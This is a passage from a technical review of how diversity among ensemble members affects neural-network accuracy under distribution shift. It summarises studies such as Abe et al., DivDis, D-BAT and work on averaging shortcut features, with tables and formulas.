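- the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between each member's prediction and the mean prediction of the others
- the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy, which is the measure of disagreement that Xia and Bouganis used for detecting unfamiliar images
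- the Jensen gap

With the Jensen gap in the formula, the training loss equals the ensemble's loss plus $(1+\gamma)$ times the gap, because the average member loss is the ensemble's loss plus the gap. At $\gamma = -1$ the gap drops out, and training minimises the ensemble's loss however badly the members do individually. Below −1 the training loss has no minimum, because as one of two members' probability for the correct class approaches zero, the gap grows without limit while the ensemble's loss stays within 0.69 of the other member's.

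Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Each had four networks of the same design, or three on ImageNet. They classed ResNet 8 and LeNet as small networks, and designs such as ResNet 18 and DenseNet 121 as large. The baseline was a standard ensemble of the same design, and they counted a result as better or worse if its accuracy differed from the baseline's by more than two standard errors.

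| | Ensembles | Better | No clear change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, diversity encouraged | 86 | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Large networks, diversity encouraged | 134 | 10% | 29% | 61% |
| Small networks, diversity discouraged | 82 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Large networks, diversity discouraged | 149 | 24% | 50% | 26% |

(The paper's counts vary slightly, with 149 ensembles in the last group in its text and 155 in its table.) Some of the large-network ensembles scored below a single ordinary network when diversity was encouraged. Discouraging diversity left 74% of the large-network ensembles as good as the baseline or better.

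Some of the four diversity terms worked better than others. Rewarding variance improved all 20 small-network ensembles that used it but worsened 25 of the 35 large-network ones. Rewarding divergence from the other members improved only 10 of 23 small-network ensembles and worsened 11. The entropy difference was the most successful term for large networks, but it improved only 7 of 34 ensembles and worsened 17.

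Many of the ensembles differ only in $\gamma$, so the share that got worse depends on which values the experimenters tried. These percentages therefore don't measure how likely a carefully tuned diversity term is to fail. Someone using the method would choose $\gamma$ on validation data and could always set it to zero. The direction of the effect is more informative, and it was the same on ImageNet. An ensemble of three ResNet 18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy with ordinary training, but 71.10% when diversity was encouraged at $\gamma = -0.5$ and 70.16% at $\gamma = -0.9$. Slightly discouraging diversity, at $\gamma = 0.1$, gave 71.37%. That difference from ordinary training could be noise, since the cost of training ruled out repeated runs.

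The pattern also appeared in fully connected networks trained on tabular forest-cover data. Encouraging the Jensen gap helped networks with two layers of 32 units but harmed those with eight layers of 1,024. Mild encouragement helped networks with eight layers of 512, while strong encouragement harmed them, which suggests that the effect reverses gradually as networks grow.

### Why large networks lose

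A diversity reward would do little harm if it acted only on examples that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. To check whether it did, Abe and colleagues took the test images on which rewarding diversity produced the most disagreement. A standard ensemble classified most of them correctly, whether its networks were small or large. The reward is therefore equally poorly targeted in both cases, but small and large networks differ in how much accuracy they have to lose.

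When all members are confident and correct, they can differ only if at least one gets worse, but when they share an error, a member that moves away from it may move towards the right answer. Suppose that a diversity reward changes one of two members on every image. On images where both gave the correct class a probability of 0.99, one drops to 0.7, and the ensemble's cross-entropy rises by 0.158. On images where both gave it 0.1, one rises to 0.4, and the cross-entropy falls by 0.916. The improvement on one error therefore offsets the damage to nearly six correct predictions. The change lowers average cross-entropy for an ensemble that is right on 80% of images, which has four correct predictions for each error, but raises it for one that is right on 95%, which has nineteen.

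Greater diversity usually does more harm than good in ensembles of large networks. A ResNet 50 ensemble made about 55% of its ImageNet predictions with confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct.

Abe and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the loss. If encouraging diversity does harm because probabilities cannot go above 1, the harm should disappear when outputs have no upper limit, because one member's overshoot can then cancel another's undershoot. When they trained large image networks with squared error instead of cross-entropy, encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. A second test, using label smoothing to train networks to be less confident, gave weaker support because it reduced the harm but did not remove it.

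The explanation does not cover the finding that discouraging diversity is mostly harmless to large networks and sometimes helps them. Abe and colleagues suggest that pushing members towards agreement reduces their variance, much as making each network larger would, but they did not test this.

### Diversity training on corrupted images

In this experiment, only the ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on shifted data, and only on CIFAR-10.1. Encouraging diversity lowered accuracy there too, but that shift is very mild. The explanation also gives a reason to test a harsher shift, because heavy corruption leaves many more wrong predictions to improve and fewer confident, correct ones to spoil. Diversity training might therefore lower accuracy on the source and still raise it on the target, provided that diversity learned from clean images carries over to corrupted ones.

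Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, did find a gain under heavy corruption. Their method rewards the members for producing outputs that are as different as possible (at right angles to one another) on generated images of pure random noise. It doesn't apply this reward to predictions on training images. The table gives accuracy at the most severe corruption of CIFAR-10 for five-member ensembles based on ResNet-20. The middle column is for negative correlation, an older penalty that acts on the training images.

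| Ensemble | No diversity term | Diversity on training images | Diversity on noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 54.3% | 53.8% | 57.9% |
| TreeNet (members share their lower layers) | 52.3% | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| BatchEnsemble (members share most weights) | 51.2% | 50.3% | 54.5% |

When the noise images were used to promote diversity, accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.3 points of the ensemble trained without a diversity term. The two weight-sharing ensembles trained this way matched five separate networks trained in the ordinary way. One would expect diversity training to help weight-sharing ensembles most, since sharing weights makes their members redundant.

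The result is compatible with that of Abe and colleagues. Despite its name, ResNet-20 is a much smaller network than ResNet-18, and diversity on training images brought no clear gain in accuracy here either. Noise images have no correct label, so disagreement on them cannot make a correct prediction wrong. It is less clear why disagreement on noise helps with blurred or foggy photographs. When Mehrtens and colleagues replaced the noise with real photographs from TinyImageNet, the TreeNet's accuracy fell to 52.0%, no better than without any diversity term. The noise may also have made each member individually more robust, but this cannot be determined from the ensemble's accuracy.

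All these comparisons are with a standard ensemble of the same small networks. Larger networks might have brought the same improvement. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, a standard ensemble of ResNet-18 networks, trained without a diversity term, scored 57.5% at the same level of corruption. That is about the same accuracy as the small networks reached with diversity training, though the comparison is rough because the training differed.

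The gains with larger networks are small or hard to attribute. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, in *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*, trained ensembles of three ResNet50 networks on ImageNet and tested them on four corruptions. Penalties that enforced diverse predictions did not improve accuracy under corruption. A loss that gave 20% of its weight to the ensemble and 80% to the individual members did better than those penalties on three of the four corruptions.

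Training with that balanced loss is almost the same as rewarding diversity. A mixture of 20% ensemble loss and 80% average member loss equals the average member loss minus 0.2 times the Jensen gap. If the outputs are averaged in the same way, this is the loss of Abe and colleagues with $\gamma = -0.2$, which encourages diversity less strongly than either setting they tried on ImageNet. So the two studies do not contradict each other. Mild encouragement may help large networks under corruption even though strong encouragement hurts them, but neither study tested that directly.

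Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, trained ensemble members to use different parts of an image by penalising those with similar saliency maps, which show the regions that most influence a prediction. With five ResNet18 networks, accuracy rose from 67.74% to 67.96% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and from 68.55% to 69.08% on corrupted CIFAR-100. Standard deviations between runs were 0.3 to 0.6 points, so both gains could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the members' predictions were no less correlated than without the penalty, even though their saliency maps differed more.

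The same study shows that the average member can be a misleading baseline. One rival method, ADP, makes members spread the probability they don't give to the correct class over different wrong classes. On ImageNet, it raised the average member's error from 25.41% to 34.56%, while the ensemble's error barely changed, from 24.84% to 24.90%. The ensemble's advantage over its average member therefore grew from 0.6 to 9.7 points, although the ensemble itself did not improve.

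Calibration can improve even when accuracy does not. In tests by Mehrtens and colleagues, ADP reduced the calibration error of separate networks under the harshest corruption from 0.170 to 0.126, with almost no change in accuracy.

Abe and colleagues also reviewed earlier methods and found substantial gains only when the networks were small or the method used extra data, such as unlabelled images similar to the target data on which ensemble members learn to disagree. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) still describes the value of explicit diversity methods as debated, especially for large models.

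### Combining different networks

Combining networks with different architectures adds diversity without adding a penalty to the training loss. To measure the benefit, Abe and colleagues drew on 31 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. They built more than 1,000 mixed ensembles, each from four networks of similar performance, and compared them with ensembles of four networks with the same architecture. The shifted test sets were CINIC-10 and corrupted ImageNet images, a harder test of shift than the one used for the training losses.

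At the same average member loss, ensembles of mixed architectures were generally slightly better. But the best ensembles on both source and target data had the best members, whose predictions differed very little. Strong networks tend to agree whatever their architecture, so mixing architectures helps less as the members improve.

This result is partly arithmetic, since an ensemble's loss must follow its average member loss whenever members vary much more in quality than in diversity. This pool ranged from AlexNet, an early and weak network, to ResNet 152, so quality was bound to dominate. The result is useful to someone choosing from such a range, but less so for choosing between equally good candidates, and it doesn't account for the extra computation that stronger networks need. Applying it under shift also requires knowing which members are best on the target, and source accuracy indicates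 this only where it correlates strongly with target accuracy ("accuracy on the line").

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compares models of similar accuracy. The study collected 82 models and, for most comparisons, used only those with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet. It paired each model with the same ResNet-50 and measured diversity as the share of images that exactly one of the two classified correctly. This share grew as the two models' training differed more. It was lowest when only the random initialization differed, and rose with different hyperparameters, then architectures, training objectives and finally datasets.

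The ensemble's accuracy rose along with it. The ResNet-50 scored 76.5% alone, and ALIGN, the most differently trained partner, scored 75.5%. Together they reached 83.4%, nearly seven points above the ResNet-50 alone. ALIGN learns from images paired with text and classified ImageNet images here without training on their labels.

Such pairs gain because they have more images on which only one member is right, and they classify a larger share of those images correctly. When two models average their probabilities, the more confident one usually determines the prediction, and differently trained models tended to be more confident where they alone were right. CLIP, for instance, did better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 on nature. Averaging works this way only if the models' confidences are comparable, so Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had to calibrate every model first.

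Even a much weaker model can improve an ensemble if its training was different enough. Combining a ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy and a version of CLIP with 63.3% raised accuracy to 77.7%. In another case, a greedy search added several models to one with 82.9% accuracy, and the ensemble reached 86.7% even though none of the added models exceeded 77.4% alone.

These gains, measured over the best member, are far larger than the slight benefit Abe and colleagues found from mixing architectures. The most likely reason is that ALIGN and CLIP had learned from enormous collections of other images, whereas changing the architecture leaves the training data the same. The ensemble therefore benefits from more data as well as from diversity, and a single model can use that data too. Another version of ALIGN scored 84.7% alone, compared with 83.4% for the pair. The main tests used ordinary ImageNet images,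 so they don't show how much of the gain would remain under distribution shift.

Rosales and colleagues tested mixed ensembles under corruption, using the best member as the baseline. They trained 14 models, including convolutional networks and transformers, and formed all 364 possible groups of three. Many groups did worse than their best member when their outputs were averaged, and most did worse with majority voting on the ordinary ImageNet validation set. The members' average accuracy predicted the gain over the best member more reliably than their disagreement did, and groups that disagreed more tended to gain less.

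That last correlation does not mean that disagreement is harmful in itself, because disagreement can partly measure how unequal the members are. A group with one strong member and two weak ones, for example, will disagree often and will probably do worse than the strong member alone. Mariet, in *Deep ensemble diversity and robustness on classification tasks*, found that more diverse ensembles tended to be better, though the relation was weaker out of distribution, so the sign of the correlation evidently depends on the pool.

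Choosing a better architecture can matter more than combining several. In a study by Rosales and colleagues, a single ResNet50's accuracy fell from 75.9% on ImageNet photographs to 35.0% when lines were overlaid on them. The accuracy of a small transformer with about the same number of parameters fell from 81.3% to 55.3%, so its lead over the ResNet50 grew from 5 points to 20.

### Capacity and perfect fit

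If large networks gain little from added diversity, there should be a size at which the benefit starts to fade. Theisen and colleagues place it near the interpolation threshold, the point at which each member has just enough capacity to classify all its training examples correctly. Their measure is the ratio $r$ of the disagreement rate to the average error rate, which is also their upper limit on the relative reduction in error from a competent vote. With $K$ classes, there is a lower limit too:

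$$\text{relative reduction in error} \;\ge\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,r - \frac{3K-4}{K}.$$

For two classes, the lower limit on the gain is $r - 1$, so a ratio of 1.5 guarantees that voting at least halves the average member's error. For ten classes, it is $1.8r - 2.6$, which guarantees an improvement only when the ratio exceeds about 1.44. In practice, the correlation between the ratio and the gain was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings.

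Theisen and colleagues then varied the size of the members. In ensembles of random-feature classifiers, which fit a linear rule to randomly generated features, both the ratio and the gain peaked at the threshold and fell beyond it. ResNet18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 followed much the same pattern. Every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of networks that fitted the training data perfectly. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on seven small language tasks, also had ratios below 1 and gained little from voting.

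Random forests are the exception because a tree stops growing once it classifies all its training examples correctly, so it can reach the threshold but not pass it. The forest therefore keeps the large gain it has at the threshold. A neural network can be made larger past the threshold, and its copies then disagree less relative to how often they err. These experiments used test data from the source distribution, so they do not show where the turning point would be under shift.

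Abe and colleagues found a matching pattern using average loss and the Jensen gap. Wider random-feature models made better ensembles at every size they tried. The improvement came from greater diversity below the threshold and from better members above it, even though those members were less diverse. Neural networks changed in the same way as they became wider or deeper. The best random forest, by contrast, was the most diverse one.

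The pattern may extend beyond classification. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) tested ensembles of image-generating diffusion models. Changing the starting weights to increase diversity was not enough to improve the ensembles. As the individual models improved, combining them raised image quality less and eventually lowered it.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) study ensembles of random-feature regression models. They prove that when the members have more than enough capacity to fit the training data, an infinite ensemble makes the same prediction at every input as a single infinitely wide model. The two therefore also agree under any distribution shift. This equality is exact without regularisation and approximate with a small amount. Finite ensembles quickly approach a single model with the same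 total number of parameters.

Unlike these models, real networks learn their features during training, so a large network may miss useful features that several smaller ones would find between them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) draws this conclusion from work by Zhang and Bottou (2023), in which an ensemble of small networks clearly beat one larger network out of distribution even though their source accuracy was similar. It also reports that Yang and colleagues (2025) got the same result after matching the number of training steps. These findings conflict with the 2022 experiments by Abe's group, in which ensembles and larger networks of equal source accuracy did about equally well on the target.

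If single networks do miss features, a diversity method should find those features without changing correct predictions. One way is to train each new network with extra weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. But a strong network may make no mistakes on its training data, even when it relies on a shortcut, and then the next network has no errors to learn from. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* gives the example of images that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph, where the digit alone can be enough to predict the label. If a few errors remain, concentrating on them is likely to teach the next network more spurious correlations.

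## Models trained to disagree about shortcut features

When a shortcut feature fits every labelled example, the labels cannot reveal that it is a shortcut. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give a medical example in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it. A classifier can score well on these images by detecting the drain, but then fail on patients who have not yet been treated. A classifier that detects the collapsed lung would score equally well on the same images, so the labelled data cannot show which classifier is better.

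Networks trained by gradient descent tend to rely on the predictive feature that is simplest to learn. This tendency is called simplicity bias. A different random initialization doesn't change which feature is simplest, so the members of a deep ensemble are likely to learn the same shortcut. Their shared error is bias, which averaging similar models doesn't reduce.

Lee and colleagues demonstrated this on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. They removed every training image in which the bird and background did not match, so the background alone predicted the label perfectly. They then measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using some target labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, so neither network did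 well on its worst group.

Unlabelled target images can help if they include some birds on the "wrong" background. A model that relies on the bird and one that relies on the background make the same predictions on the labelled data but different ones on these images. Two methods from 2022, DivDis and D-BAT, train ensemble members to fit the labelled data and disagree on the unlabelled data.

### DivDis

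DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains one network with several output layers, or heads, on top of shared lower layers. Each head $f_i$ acts as a member, and $\hat y_i$ is its prediction. The training loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal L_{\text{source}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\bigr) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr).$$

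The first term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled source data, which trains every head to fit those labels. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled target data, which measures how far their joint predictions are from those of two statistically independent heads. The third keeps each head's overall mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix $p(y)$, such as that of the source labels.

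Suppose each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water in the target data. If both heads rely on the background, they always agree, and their mutual information is log 2, or 0.693. If one relies on the bird and the other on the background, all four pairs of predictions are equally common, and the mutual information is zero. The mutual information is also 0.693 if both heads use the same feature but one reverses the other's answer on every target image, so the loss discourages this too, whereas simply rewarding disagreement would not. A head that gave every image the same label would also bring the mutual information to zero, which is why the loss needs its third term.

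The second stage selects one head. The algorithm finds the target images on which the heads' predictions differ most, a person labels them, and the head with the highest accuracy on them makes all further predictions. By default, DivDis has two heads and uses 16 labels. Lee and colleagues found that a single label could be enough on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. A person can also choose a head without target labels by checking which part of the image each head relies on.

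On the altered Waterbirds data, the selected head had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 36.0% for a model selected from an ordinary ensemble. Both results included a selection step, so the gain came from the diversity training. With four target labels, DivDis also beat two fine-tuning methods that had 128.

DivDis does less well when the shortcut is imperfect and other methods have more information. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, its accuracy in the worst group was 55.0%. Just Train Twice, which retrains a network with extra weight on its first errors, reached 81.1% when the experimenters used group labels to tune it. Without group labels for tuning, Just Train Twice fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

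### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed D-BAT, short for "diversity by disagreement training", at about the same time. It trains separate networks one after another. The first network, $h_1$, trains in the ordinary way. For a task with two classes, the second network, $h_2$, minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{source}}(h_2) \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\Bigl[-\log\bigl(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

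where $\tilde x$ is an unlabelled example, $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that the first network gives to class 0, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the disagreement term. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both give class 1 a probability of 0.9, that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second network gives class 1 a probability of only 0.1, the chance rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. With more than two classes, D-BAT treats one network's predicted class as the first class and groups all the others into the second.

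Pagliardini and colleagues justify D-BAT with a worst-case argument. They assume that some rule is correct on both the source and target data. The first model's error on the target data then cannot exceed its disagreement with whichever source-fitting model differs from it most on those data. D-BAT tries to find that model. In a simplified setting with two equally predictive features, such as colour and shape, they prove that if the first model uses only colour, the second will use only shape. The proof requires unlabelled data that contain the features in new combinations.

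D-BAT can also fail by learning a new shortcut. If source and target images are easy to tell apart, the second network's predictions can agree with the first's on images that look like the source and disagree on the rest, without the second network learning any other useful feature.

### The chosen member and the averaged ensemble

The best-known results of both methods are for one selected ensemble member. Pagliardini and colleagues also report results for the averaged predictions of two-member ensembles on three datasets: Waterbirds, Camelyon17 (the tissue images from different hospitals) and Office-Home (pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in several styles). The Waterbirds images here are the standard ones, in which the background is an imperfect shortcut, and the scores are overall accuracies.

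| Target | Ordinary, single | Ordinary, averaged | D-BAT, selected | D-BAT, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Camelyon17, unlabelled images from another hospital | 80.3% | 80.9% | 88.8% | 85.9% |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 52.0% | 51.1% | 52.7% |

On Waterbirds and Camelyon17, the selected member does better than an ensemble that averages both members' predictions. This is expected when one member uses the right feature and the other uses the shortcut. Suppose they are equally confident and the shortcut is right on half the target images. Both members are correct on that half, but they contradict each other on the rest. Their average there is an even split, so the ensemble is right only half the time. Its overall accuracy is then 75%, midway between the 100% of the member that uses the right feature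 and the 50% of the other.

The real ensembles lost much less. The first D-BAT network trains normally, so its accuracy on Camelyon17 should be close to the 80.3% of an ordinary network. The average member would then score about 87%, about five points below the averaged ensemble. By a similar estimate, the average member on Waterbirds does as well as the ensemble. Office-Home has no such dominant shortcut, and averaging beats the selected member there, though D-BAT adds only 0.7 points to either score.

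For D-BAT's largest gains, Pagliardini and colleagues report accuracy only for the selected member, not for the averaged ensemble. On digits whose colour perfectly predicts the label in training, D-BAT raised target accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2%. On images that join a digit to an item of clothing, it raised accuracy from 52.9% to 94.8%, and on those that join a digit to a vehicle, from 50.0% to 73.3%.

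Keeping one member is the most drastic form of pruning, and it can raise accuracy when there is a strong shortcut. Choosing which member to keep requires evidence about the target distribution, because all members fit the source data by design. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests keeping many near-optimal models and switching between them when one fails, though it focuses mainly on deliberate attacks. The main experiments on DivDis and D-BAT do not compare either method with a larger single network.

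### Which unlabelled data, and which network

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested how much the two methods depend on the unlabelled data. They describe these data by their spurious ratio, the share of examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer. With two classes, the shortcut is always right at a ratio of 1, balanced at 0.5, where it carries no information about the label, and reversed at 0.

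Their main example uses points in a square centred on zero. The true rule puts points to the right of the vertical axis in class 1. The shortcut puts points below the horizontal axis in class 1. The labelled points all come from the upper-left and lower-right quarters, where the rules agree. Assuming that the first model learns the shortcut, Benoit and colleagues derive which straight boundary each method finds next. (They use a version of DivDis that trains its members in sequence, to make the comparison fair.)

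| Shortcut in the unlabelled data | Second model from D-BAT | Second model from DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | The true rule | A diagonal halfway between the shortcut and the true rule |
| Balanced | The reverse of the shortcut | The true rule |

When the shortcut is reversed in the unlabelled data, a first model that relies on it is wrong on every unlabelled point, so a second model that always contradicts the first is right on all of them. DivDis makes the second model agree with the first on half of these points, so the second model is wrong on that half. When the shortcut is balanced in the unlabelled data, the second model should be independent of the first, but D-BAT makes it disagree so much that it learns the reverse of the shortcut. The second model then gets every labelled point wrong, because the disagreement term has overridden the labels.

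Neural networks showed the same preferences on images that join a digit to a vehicle. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the unlabelled data moved away from each method's best ratio, and changing the strength of disagreement or adding members did not make up the loss. The failure is not always as complete as in the square, though. D-BAT still reached 94.8% and 73.3% in its original tests on clothing and vehicles, where the unlabelled data were also balanced. Its ten-class test on coloured digits was closer to its ideal conditions, because a random colour matches the label only one time in ten.

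The choice of network mattered nearly as much as the data. On Office-Home and the altered Waterbirds data, the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining scored 10 to 20 points below the best. No combination was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which would do best.

Which network performs best can depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built two unlabelled sets from CIFAR-10 and kept the labelled data the same. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using a ResNet18. With the other, the fully connected network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet18 rose to 77.0%. Each network did well only when the unlabelled data reversed the shortcut it tended to learn first.

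Training more members made no meaningful difference to these problems, even though a larger collection should be more likely to include the right rule. With the second-best network on the altered Waterbirds data, D-BAT's best member scored 57.1% whether there were two, three, four or five members. For DivDis, the best scores with two to five heads were all between 48% and 52%, and accuracy declined with many more heads, up to 64.

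Diversity alone does not guarantee a good member. With two classes, $n$ target examples have $2^n$ possible labellings. Benoit and colleagues prove that $2n-1$ members can differ from one another on at least half the examples without any being right on more than half. For example, if two examples both belong to class A, three members could predict AB, BA and BB. Each pair differs on at least one example, and no member gets more than one right. DivDis and D-BAT therefore rely on the network's learning tendencies to make a useful second rule more likely than the many useless ones.

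All of these scores assume an oracle that always selects the best member. Selection from a few labels could do no better.

### Disagreement on ImageNet

It is not obvious what unlabelled data would break the shortcuts in a dataset as broad as ImageNet. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, avoid the question by applying D-BAT's disagreement term to the labelled training images, with more weight on difficult ones. The weight of image $n$ in a training batch is

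$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on that image and $\bar\ell$ is its mean loss over the batch. Images with a high loss get more weight. Early in training, when the mean loss is high, all the weights are small, because the ensemble's errors don't yet show which images are hard. To save computation, the method compares only one random pair of members per batch and trains only the last two layers of a large pretrained transformer.

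Abe and colleagues found that rewarding diversity on training images mostly creates disagreement on images the ensemble already classifies correctly. Weighting the reward by loss should shift more of the disagreement to images the ensemble gets wrong.

The table gives results on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other non-photographic versions of ImageNet objects. A single ordinary model scored 44.7%.

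| How the members are combined | 5 members | 50 members |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged predictions | 48.7% | 53.8% |
| Averaged weights | 46.1% | 46.5% |

With oracle selection, which uses target labels to pick one member for the whole test set, the method did only about as well as the best alternatives. With five members, an ordinary ensemble whose members were trained with different settings did better on this measure than the dedicated diversity methods. Unlike in the DivDis and D-BAT results on strong shortcuts, the gain here comes from combining the members, none of which is unusually good on its own.

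The gain was large on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify. Averaging 50 members gave 50.6%, compared with 42.5% for an ordinary ensemble with varied training settings, 38.8% for one with uniform settings, and 37.9% for a single model. The gain was smaller on corrupted images, where five members scored 40.6% at the harshest level of corruption, about two points above a single model.

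The plain ensemble was a weak baseline. Its members shared all but their last two layers, and on ordinary validation images five of them gave an average of only 1.05 different answers per image. Fully separate networks would be less redundant. Rubinstein and colleagues also did not compare the ensemble with a larger single model. At this scale, DivDis and D-BAT did no better on ImageNet-A than one ordinary model, scoring 36.3% and 37.8% with five members averaged. However, the D-BAT version trained its members in parallel rather than in sequence.

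Training models to disagree also made their disagreement better at detecting unfamiliar images. Xia and Bouganis had found that disagreement did this poorly in ordinary ensembles. Rubinstein and colleagues scored disagreement by taking the highest probability any member gives to each class and averaging these over the classes. On one collection of unfamiliar images, the chance that an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one rose from 0.589 for an ordinary ensemble to 0.941 for one trained to disagree. The averaged confidence of an ensemble with varied settings was nearly as good, at 0.923. But the ensemble that best detected corrupted images classified only 1.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

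### Diluting shortcuts by averaging

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose that averaging can help even when every member relies on shortcuts, as long as the members rely on different ones. Each shortcut then has less influence on the average, and when shortcuts fail in different directions, their errors partly cancel.

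Suppose all the dogs in the training data are black and indoors, all the cows are on grass, and all the camels have brown fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and scores the image 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. Another uses shape and fur color, and its scores are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both models predict the wrong animal, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the ensemble correctly predicts a dog. Majority voting would not have predicted a dog, because neither model scores dog highest.

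Their mathematical model has three classes, and each feature a classifier uses adds one point to the class it indicates. Reliable features always indicate the right class. A shortcut does so in training, but on the target data it takes a random value with probability $p$, so it indicates each wrong class with probability $p/3$.

Take a classifier with two reliable features and three shortcuts, and let $p$ be 0.9. Each shortcut then indicates each wrong class with probability 0.3. The classifier fails if all three indicate the same wrong class, which has a probability of 0.054. If two indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other (probability 0.162), the right class is tied at two points and loses half the time. The total error is 0.054 + 0.081 = 13.5%. Averaging two such classifiers with no features in common gives four reliable features and six shortcuts. The proportions are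 the same, but six shortcuts are much less likely to line up, and the error falls to 2.7%. (The paper's formula for the single classifier implies an error of 8.1%, but its own simulation gives 13.4%.)

The benefit depends on how many shortcuts the members share. If each of two members uses $n_v$ reliable features and $n_s$ shortcuts, of which $o$ are common to both, the ensemble's target accuracy increases with

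$$\frac{2\bigl[(1-p)\,n_s+n_v\bigr]}{\sqrt{2n_s+2o}}.$$

This is $\sqrt2$ times the value for a single member when the members share no shortcuts. When they share every shortcut, it equals the single member's value, so averaging does not help.

The ensemble can also do worse than its better member. Lin and colleagues show that this happens when the other member is much weaker, for example because it has learned no reliable features. The ensemble's advantage comes from using more features, and in this model a single classifier that used all ten would do exactly as well as the ensemble of two.

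Their evidence from real images comes from WiSE-FT, a method by Wortsman and colleagues that averages the weights of a pretrained network with those of its fine-tuned version. Here the network is CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the five shifted test sets include ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a set of sketches.

| Network | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.3% | 58.1% |
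| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| Averaged weights | 81.7% | 63.0% |

On the shifted sets, the averaged network is 7.0 points better than the mean of the two originals and 4.9 points better than the pretrained one. Its lead over whichever original is better on each set ranges from 1.1 points on ImageNet-R to 5.7 on the sketches. On ImageNet itself, that lead is only 0.4 points.

Lin and colleagues then sorted the test images by which of the three networks classified them correctly. The averaged network was right on a substantial number of images that both original networks got wrong, like the brown dog on grass. Images that both originals got right and the averaged network got wrong made up only about 0.5% of each set. On ImageNet-R, the net gain from these two groups was larger than the entire 1.1-point improvement.

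Averaging must therefore have lost some accuracy on the ImageNet-R images where exactly one original network was right. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in the fine-tuned network, which lets its mistakes dominate. On ImageNet-A, its average confidence was above 70%, but its accuracy was 37%. Fine-tuning it in a way that limits confidence raised the averaged network's mean accuracy on the shifted sets from 63.0% to 64.9%.

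These corrections fit the explanation but don't prove it, because nobody has a list of the shortcuts in ordinary photographs. A controlled test on handwritten digits is more direct. In one version, each image had 32 coloured patches, and every patch's colour separately predicted the digit in training. In the other, all the patches in an image shared one colour, so there was only one shortcut. The table gives target accuracy when the members of each ensemble differed only in their random starts.

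| Probability that a shortcut fails ($p$) | 32 shortcuts: 1 model | 2 models | 16 models | One shortcut: 1 model | 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.7% | 78.9% | 86.8% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| 0.8 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 64.9% | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| 0.9 | 26.7% | 29.9% | 34.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |

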